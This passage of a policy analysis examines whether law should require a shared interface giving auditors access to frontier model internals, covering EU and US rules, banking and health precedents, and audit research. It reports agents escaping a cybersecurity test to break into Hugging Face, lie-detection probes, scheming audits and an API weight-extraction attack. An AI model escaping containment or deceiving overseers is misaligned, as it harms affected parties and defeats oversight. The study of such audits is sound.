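As with ONNX and MCP, a shared interface would save evaluators from writing a separate connector for each developer. But each developer builds one server either way, so it gains almost nothing by using the same interface as its rivals. A law that required access without specifying an interface would therefore leave evaluators with the duplicated work.

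The argument's weak point is that nobody seems to have measured the value of outside access to model internals. A regulator who overestimates that value could impose a large cost for little benefit.

### Who argues for deeper access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for deeper access. It proposes giving auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information", including model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. The level of access would depend on the audit's scope and how much confidence it is meant to provide. The paper criticizes current practice because developers grant such access mostly through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and because developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

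Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend the next one as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible where possible. A shared interface would make that easier, though this is an inference, not one of their recommendations.

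To get companies to cooperate, they mainly propose audit requirements in government procurement, clearer rules on insurance for AI risks, accreditation of auditors, and legal protection for good-faith research. In the example above, procurement and insurance raise b, because a developer that refuses an audit loses contracts or pays more for insurance. These measures would give access some legal backing without creating a general right to it.

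An earlier paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), argues on technical grounds that auditors who see only inputs and outputs miss too much. It also argues that technical, physical and legal safeguards can limit the risks of giving them more access.

Legislators have gone furthest towards a legal right of access. The EU has given its own regulator this right, and three Republicans and three Democrats in the US House of Representatives have proposed one for private auditors. Both texts describe access in terms of what an evaluation needs, and neither names a technical specification.

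### The European rules

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, the category that includes the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office may do this when the information a developer has supplied isn't enough to judge whether it complies with the law, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and a developer that refuses faces a fine.

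Article 92 mentions APIs, but only as a channel. It doesn't fix the requests that an API must accept or what the replies mean.

More detail came with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on July 20 and which took effect in August. The access that the Commission requests may include:

- the weights and the source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
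- every level of access that the developer's own employees have
- access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"

The last item could almost describe an internals interface, since inspecting and modifying would cover both reading activations and changing them during a run. But the regulation doesn't define "system state", which could also mean something shallower, such as the stored history of a conversation.

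Each decision to request access must specify the technical means, tools, conditions and time limit. It may also set minimum speeds. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may require it to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity if this is necessary for confidentiality. Such a requirement could conflict with the request records that an internals interface would need for security.

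Europe therefore has a strong right of access but no shared interface. Only the European Commission and the experts it appoints have this right, so a university researcher can't invoke it. An expert who has had a contract with any developer in the past year may have trouble showing independence, because the Commission must take such contracts into account.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers a somewhat wider group of evaluators. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter commits signatories to give independent external evaluators adequate access, free of charge, to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' chains of thought. There are exceptions for models similar to ones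 already shown to be safe. Developers may provide this access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights, so two signatories can meet the commitment in incompatible ways.

### The American rules

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two federal rights of access. The first would belong to auditors who check each year whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. It would apply to any developer that, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer would have to give its auditor timely access to all "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information that the auditor reasonably needs.

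The second right applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the framework itself is adequate and to report at least every six months. The verifier's right of access covers much the same things as the first, but the developer's security restrictions must be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier must report any material limit on its access. A developer that withholds access could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

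An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its procedures will seldom need activations, but a licensed verifier has a stronger claim to access. For example, if a developer's safety case depends on a probe that detects deception, the verifier can hardly judge the case without testing the probe. The term "systems" is broad enough to include the servers where the probe runs.

The access provisions of the bill, H.R. 9925, don't specify an interface. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments and might be able to specify an interface in them, though the bill doesn't require it to. The drafters did ask for a common format elsewhere, by requiring developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action in its September record.

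Illinois has already enacted a narrower right. Its governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's text before final passage, gives that auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the enacted law in the same terms. The word "materials" suggests documents more than a live connection to a model. The bill's section headed "Interoperability" concerns how Illinois treats federal rules on reporting incidents, not software.

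California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law neither requires developers to hire these organizations nor gives the organizations a right of access. A California State Senate press release from the bill's author called it a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish assessment standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

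SB 813 could still matter for a shared interface because the agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups would bring together people who would build an interface and people who would use it, who are now split between the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Evaluator Forum. However, the law does not require the groups to discuss interfaces.

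Together, the rules require a good deal of access but no shared interface:

| Rule | Status | Duty to give access | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92, and Regulation 2026/1755 | In force | Yes, at the Commission's request | No, each decision sets the technical means |
| EU Code of Practice | In use since 2025, voluntary | Yes, for companies that signed | No, the developer chooses the means |
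| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee as of September 2026 | Yes, if enacted | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Yes, for the annual auditor | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026, criteria due by 2028 | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Deals with registering auditors | Deals with registering auditors |

The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 doesn't alter this, because it is voluntary.

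### Open banking in the United Kingdom

Governments have mandated shared interfaces in other industries, including British banking. In August 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the large, established banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Only about 3 percent of people with personal accounts switched banks in a year. As one remedy, the CMA ordered the nine largest banks to create and fund a body that would write a common API.

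With a customer's permission, an approved company can use this API to read the customer's transactions or start a payment. A budgeting app can therefore show accounts from several banks on one screen without asking for the customer's passwords. The CMA had earlier work to build on, since a working group of banks and technology firms had outlined such a standard early in 2016 at the government's request.

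The service opened in January 2018, although several of the nine banks needed more time. The CMA did not declare the program complete until 2024. Adoption was slow at first, with about 1 million users in January 2020, but open banking had 10 million users in mid-2024 and roughly 15 million in 2025.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect on the same day in January 2018, gave licensed companies a similar right to access customers' accounts but didn't specify a single API. Industry groups then wrote several, including one from the Berlin Group and another from the French organization STET. A company that wanted to serve customers across Europe had to support several versions or pay an intermediary to do so. The directive also applied in the UK, which was still subject to EU law, so the UK's common API came from the CMA's additional order. This is good evidence that a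 right of access doesn't produce a shared interface by itself. It is weaker evidence about whether the shared interface increased adoption, because British and continental banking differ in many other ways.

### FHIR and American health records

In 2015 the US Department of Health and Human Services added APIs to its certification criteria for electronic health records but did not choose a standard. The following year Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which called for APIs that make health information available "without special effort". The department's 2020 rule named a standard, Release 4 of Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), and gave developers of certified software until the end of 2022 to support it.

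FHIR was almost a decade old by then. The Australian programmer Grahame Grieve began it in 2011, and HL7, a standards organization for health data, developed it further. Large record-system vendors joined a project to test it in 2014, and Apple used it in 2018 to bring hospital records to the iPhone. By that year, about half of the certified developers used some version of FHIR. The rule required the rest to adopt a standard that much of the market had already chosen.

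The rule was also backed by a strong financial incentive, since hospitals that don't use certified software risk lower payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. By 2022, roughly two thirds of American hospitals were using such standardized APIs to let patients see their records through apps. Part of that growth would probably have happened without the rule, given how far FHIR had already spread.

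For model internals, a regulator can't yet repeat what the department did with FHIR, because no group of closed developers has tried out a common specification. NNsight and TransformerLens come closest, but both were built around open-weight models. Open banking is the more relevant precedent because it applied to a few large companies, as a rule for frontier developers would, and the regulator made those companies pay for a body that wrote the missing standard.

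The analogy is weaker on who is entitled to the data. Banks and hospitals hold information about their customers, who can give an app permission to fetch it. A model's activations don't belong to any customer in this way, so a regulator would need a different justification, such as public safety. Open banking also protected competition by helping new firms win customers from old ones, whereas most users of an internals interface would be evaluators who don't compete with the developers.

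### Fixing a technique too early

The most serious objection to a mandated interface is that regulators may choose a technique before anyone knows which one works. Farrell and Simcoe thought government involvement was easiest to defend when there is little doubt about the best design, but the best design for research on model internals is still in doubt. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager judged the methods of this research too immature for an API. NNsight has since changed how researchers request gradients, so a rule that specified the older form would already be out of date.

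California's Chamber of Commerce made a related argument against AB 1405. Its representative, according to Citizen Portal, called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits. Her argument applies at least as well to interfaces, where practice is even less settled.

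Regulators can reduce this danger by separating the duty to provide an interface from the interface's specification. The American health rule names a version of FHIR, but it also lets developers move to newer approved versions before the government rewrites the rule. An AI regulator could do the same, and could require only a few operations, such as reading and replacing a layer's output.

The EU has gone further and lets each decision specify the technical means of access. This avoids prescribing a single technique, but it loses most of the benefit of a common standard, because one decision might require a remote API and the next on-site access at the developer's office.

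### Late standards and diverging jurisdictions

Formal standards for the AI Act have been late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft of one of the main standards, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, partly because companies would otherwise have had to comply without the standards.

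Those standards deal with matters such as risk management and data quality, and a standard for a narrow API might take less time to write. But its drafters would have to settle questions on which interpretability tools still differ, including what to call the same point in different models. If lawmakers made a right of access depend on a finished standard, evaluators might wait years for any access.

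A government doesn't have to rely on formal standards bodies, though, or wait for their consensus. The CMA had a new organization write its API and could order the banks to carry on when they disagreed. The banks began offering the API about 17 months after the CMA's final report. The EU's Code of Practice took a little over nine months to draft, although it came two months late.

Critics also worry that jurisdictions will adopt different rules, so that developers have to build several interfaces. American states currently differ more in whether they require audits than in how auditors get access. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as largely harmonized, but only Illinois requires annual independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties of this kind. The Office of Rep. Lori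 Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the three states' laws as the closely related statutes that this provision targets.

The Illinois law and the federal bill also describe the developer's safeguards in nearly the same words. Under both, a developer can stop the auditor from copying or removing materials and can insist that the review take place on its premises. A developer could therefore comply with both without a remote interface, by letting the auditor use its in-house tools on site, and it would have no legal reason to make those tools resemble a competitor's. The federal bill's licensed verifiers might get better access, since any restriction on them must be narrowly tailored.

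The European Commission could create a shared interface without new legislation. It has to specify the technical means whenever it requests access, so it could specify the same short list of operations and the same request format in every decision. A developer that had built a server to support them for one evaluation could reuse it in the next, and might prefer to offer it to other regulators instead of building another. The Commission would first have to open enough evaluations for developers to expect further requests. Each request would also have to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, which may not always require access to internals.

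## Who would use an internals interface and what it would cost to offer one

Developers might offer an interface to model internals even if no law requires it, as long as enough people want it and it costs little enough to run. The analogy with ONNX, chat completions and MCP is weakest here, because none of them required a company to expose something it was trying to protect.

### What each interface exposes

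| Interface | What a company exposes | The company's starting point |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX | A model file, including the weights | It had chosen to ship the model |
| Chat completions | Text from its models | It already sold the text |
| MCP | Tools and data, if it runs a server | It wanted AI applications to use them |
| Internals interface | Activations, gradients and the effects of changing them | It keeps the model secret |

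A firm that supported chat completions risked losing some customers, but a developer that opens its model's internals could help a competitor copy its most valuable asset. The speed with which rivals adopted the three conventions is therefore weak evidence of how readily developers would adopt an internals interface. The conventions are a better guide to which format would win once several developers had decided to give access.

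How much an internals interface exposes about a model depends on which values the server returns and how many of them one user can collect. Reading a few activations in a single request reveals far less than having the weights. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 25 million times as much as one layer's activations for one token. But users send many requests, and some values reveal more than their size suggests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk, but that certain products of weights and activations may let an outsider reconstruct parts of the model.

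### Who wants access

Safety researchers and auditors are the most obvious users. *Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026) lists more than a dozen kinds of outside groups that could use better access to frontier models, including evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, academic laboratories and government institutes. The post is mainly about outsiders using the best models to speed up their own work. One commenter distinguishes this from studying the models themselves, considers the two about equally important, and says APIs to internals matter much more for the second.

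Much of the discussion under the post was about more basic problems. Researchers complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model blocked harmless work, and one commenter wrote that Apollo didn't have a version without the strictest filters on AI research. Evaluators who still have to negotiate for unfiltered answers may not make access to activations their top priority.

Companies that build products on closed models are a second possible group of users. They might want to find out why a model failed, or to run a monitor that reads its activations and flags problems. Casper and colleagues note that inside access makes it possible to trace a flaw to particular components and repair it more precisely. But customers of a closed model can't make most of these repairs themselves, so monitoring is probably the stronger reason for them to want access. Customers who badly need internals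 can also switch to an open-weight model, which exposes all of them.

Nobody seems to have measured this commercial demand. The closest evidence is discouraging, since OpenAI is winding down fine-tuning, which probably appeals to more customers than access to activations would. One argument for that decision, given in the blog post *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), is that larger models keep improving at more tasks, so customers have less need to adjust the weights. The post doesn't discuss theft, and a developer may drop deeper access simply because too few customers need it.

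The third group is the developers' own staff, who already study internals with in-house tools such as Anthropic's Garçon. They don't need a format that works across companies, but their work gives each company a reason to build and maintain some kind of interface.

### The case for looking inside

Auditors' demand depends on how much more they can learn from internals than from answers alone. Casper and colleagues argue that they can learn much more. A finite number of queries can show that a model fails but can't rule out failures on untried inputs. Developers who know the tests can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

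Access to a model's internals gives auditors more ways to search for failures. They can use gradients to find which input changes push the model towards a failure. They can also alter activations directly to find failures that are hard to trigger with any text they would think to write. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that safety training only suppressed.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. With access to activations, the auditor can also train classifiers to detect which kind of user the model is talking to. If the auditor's classifiers fail, the model probably doesn't carry the information it would need to pander. This evidence is stronger than a comparison of answers but not conclusive,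 since a better classifier might succeed.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. They say it carries fewer risks than deeper access, works for any architecture and tests the system as it would behave in practice. They leave open when an auditor needs deeper access.

### Access, data and compute

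Cen returned to that question in a later study, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which varied all three resources at once. An auditor trains a probe, in this case a small neural network, to answer an audit question about a model. Access is the number of the model's layers that the probe can see, counting inward from the output. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the number of parameters in the probe.

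They trained a probe for every combination of the three, 64 times each with different random choices, and drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If plenty of data with little access lies on the same curve as little data with plenty of access, an auditor can trade one for the other. They did this for three tasks:

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
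| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Most useful resource | Data and compute | Access | Access, mostly the first layer opened |

For fairness, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and with probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This is expected because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can already see outputs mainly needs more of them.

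For detecting manipulation, by contrast, neither more data nor more compute could make up for seeing only the model's final predictions. The simulated developer replaced the model's answer with its answer to a similar input that flipped the result, choosing the input so that the switch was hard to notice. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the final predictions stayed at about 0.5 with any amount of data or compute. Averaged over the data and compute budgets, the logit added 0.08 to the score, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer closest to the input 0.05.

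### Lie detection in four language models

The lie-detection task is the closest to an audit of a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). The transcripts came from an existing dataset in which a user asks whether a statement is true and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

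On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised probes' scores by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, probes scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. More data thus made up for much of the missing access, but on average not all of it. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

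The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Probes given only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. Probes on Mistral also kept improving with access to deeper layers, and more data could make up for missing layers on that model. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing Gemma might set it too low for Mistral.

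The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model changes its usual answer because of a user's harmful intent, Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More access sometimes lowered the scores on new kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the training lies. A company selling a lie detector built on activations would have trouble promising that it worked outside the cases it was trained on.

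The diminishing returns favor a cautious interface. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers before giving it to the probes. In most of these tests, an interface that returned 256 numbers per reply from a single layer would have given auditors nearly all the benefit of full access.

This result may overstate or understate how much auditors need access to internals. The probes were given how often each word piece occurred in a text but not the order, so an auditor who could read the replies, check the facts or ask the question again might need internals less. But the experiments tested only reading activations, so they don't measure how much auditors gain from changing activations or computing gradients, which they need to do to find causes. Goyal and colleagues also mention an earlier auditing exercise in which a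 team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. The largest model they tested themselves had 72 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for large models across other kinds of audit.

### What a model's answers give away

Even a service that returns no activations can reveal information about its model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the answers to many ordinary API requests to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation, for less than $20. They also worked out the undisclosed width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had given permission for the experiments and confirmed the results.

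The final layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to other layers. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The attack relied on the logit bias, and token probabilities made it about ten times cheaper. In 2023 OpenAI had also stopped customers from combining two other options that it still allowed separately. Security may therefore be another reason, besides a lack of interested customers, why Anthropic and Google don't support logit bias and token probabilities in their OpenAI-compatible interfaces.

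Both settings had seemed harmless, and each has legitimate uses. An internals interface would offer many more operations, and reviewing them one at a time wouldn't show that they were safe together. Most of the defenses that Carlini and colleagues discuss also have drawbacks. For example, adding noise to the logits makes them less useful, especially to an auditor who wants exact, repeatable measurements, and limiting requests requires the developer to keep track of what each user has already asked.

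Rivals can also imitate a model by training on its answers, without learning any of its weights. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks on the weights threaten developers more than this kind of imitation does. If these attacks don't, the added risk from exposing a few activations may be small compared with the risk companies already accept by selling text.

Besides theft, developers have to fear what an audit might find. Casper and colleagues point out that a thorough audit may reveal poor performance, security flaws or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. They expect developers to limit access for these reasons unless the law requires more. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.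 Better security would not reduce a company's interest in keeping embarrassing findings from outsiders.

### The proposed safeguards

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, believe that companies can probably manage the security risks. Their main technical safeguard is an API through which evaluators run approved analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer would log who connected and what they did, give each evaluator only the access their role requires, and issue temporary accounts that expire automatically. Contracts would add confidentiality duties and rules for the evaluation. For work on the company's premises, Charnock and colleagues suggest screened personnel, escorts and supervised reading rooms.

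An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues respond that employees may pose a greater risk of this, because developers regularly recruit one another's researchers. They also propose a procedure that would let a developer dispute a specific request and have someone rule on it.

More ambitious tools aren't ready for routine use. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let an evaluator run a test on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove a claim about a model without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues expect that both will need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

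They sort access into three levels:

- AL1 gives evaluators black-box access, including versions of the model with fewer safeguards.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over how the model chooses tokens.
- AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients.

They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. Most of an internals interface belongs to AL3, and in January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Their confidence in the safeguards therefore rests on evidence from other industries and reasoning about the technology, not on a trial with a frontier model. They also suggest that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh its drawbacks, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. But those assessments were mostly black-box, so they are better evidence that black-box access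 is worthwhile.

Safeguards also take up staff time, which may be scarce in the weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues propose that each company appoint one person to coordinate evaluations, and that companies and evaluators follow common standards such as AEF-1 to shorten negotiations. Evaluators are short of time too. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with a week can't spend three days learning a developer's in-house tools, so a shared interface would be most valuable when time is this short, although Charnock and colleagues don't make that argument.

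### Interfaces built for employees

Giving outsiders access could become less risky if companies build secure interfaces for their own staff. The commenter who distinguished studying models from using them makes this argument under Nardo's post, mainly about fine-tuning but also about other APIs. The commenter expects that as models become more capable, companies will want to rely less on trusting every employee and more on systems that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access. Larger workforces and government pressure would give companies further reason to build such systems. If there were one outside user for every five employees with access, the commenter thinks a company could include the outsiders without much more risk.

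*The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post from the safety organization Redwood Research, describes Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines that lets customers fine-tune and run open-weight models through an API. The post argues that researchers can do many kinds of work this way without direct access to the model, so AI companies could use the same design to reduce the number of people and AI systems with that access. A comment on the post adds that Tinker's users, like NDIF's, can't run arbitrary code on the machine that holds the weights.

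In an invented example, a secure internals service costs $10 million a year. Admitting outsiders adds $2 million for screening and support and brings in $4 million. A developer that built the service only for outsiders would lose $8 million a year, but one whose own staff need it anyway would gain $2 million by opening it. If outside access also creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a model worth $5 billion is stolen, the expected loss is $5 million, and opening the service leaves the second developer $3 million worse off. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is $1 million, and the developer still gains $1 million.

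In this example the engineering costs matter less than the probability of theft, which nobody can yet estimate well. A developer that had run a secure interface for its own staff for several years would at least know how often people had tried to misuse it.

Each company would probably design such an interface around its own code and layer names, so the first interfaces would be private and incompatible. ONNX and MCP also began in-house, but Facebook and Anthropic benefited when others adopted them. Anthropic has a working internal tool, Garçon, but doesn't appear to have opened it to customers.

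## Whether evaluators inside the companies replace a shared interface

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised some outsiders much deeper access than before. Instead of opening an API, they are bringing people in as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work temporarily on a developer's premises and in its systems. If this gives evaluators what they need, demand for an interface to model internals could fade before anyone builds one. It could also increase that demand, because someone who evaluates models at several companies would want to use the same tools at each.

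### From a pledge to a program

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. But companies usually called in outside testers only after training, shortly before a release. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many in the field consider this too late, because a model can start to misbehave during training or while employees use it internally.

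An incident in July 2026 gave this complaint more weight. OpenAI's agents left the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days but needed six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

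On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge the same day and promised "employee-like access". Six days later Anthropic chose its first partner, Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, could observe models during training and could speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic added that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

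Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for such evaluators to be independent, with no owners among the frontier companies, no other significant business with them and no pay that depends on the findings. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

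On September 29 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The signatories left open how to conduct these reviews. A company could probably keep this promise by hiring a firm that only sends prompts and reads answers, so the accord creates little pressure for access to internals and none for a common way of providing it.

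### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on October 5. According to one Reuters source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

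Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions, but did not ask to approve whole reports.

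The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, and an API would not remove this problem for the companies. A researcher who found a direction for deception in a closed model's activations would want to publish the layer and the method, and the developer might object to both. But each embedded team now negotiates its own publication terms, while an API with many users would need one set for all of them.

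Access by invitation can also affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that some of their choices in drafting and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. An evaluator with a standing right to use an interface would have less reason to worry about the next invitation, unless the developer could cancel its account.

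In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### The four agreements at OpenAI

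On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research organization. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff, according to a company list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said the program supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

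Apollo will send six people to OpenAI to investigate whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behavior, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the materials for this work include records of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also chooses which employees Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest names.

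METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. A second METR project would test OpenAI's monitoring of its models, but the two sides were still discussing its scope, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own safety evaluations capture deception and similar behavior. It takes no payment, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most complete published terms of the four.

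| | Duration | Resources opened | Publication terms | Work on internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, no start date announced | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, training records with reasoning traces, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | None announced |
| Goodfire | None reported | Internal models and systems, including signals from training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication as the work proceeds | Yes, on Goodfire's own platform |
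| METR | None reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information | None announced |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A few models with raw chains of thought, selected safety evaluations, past transcripts, safety documents | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished | None announced |

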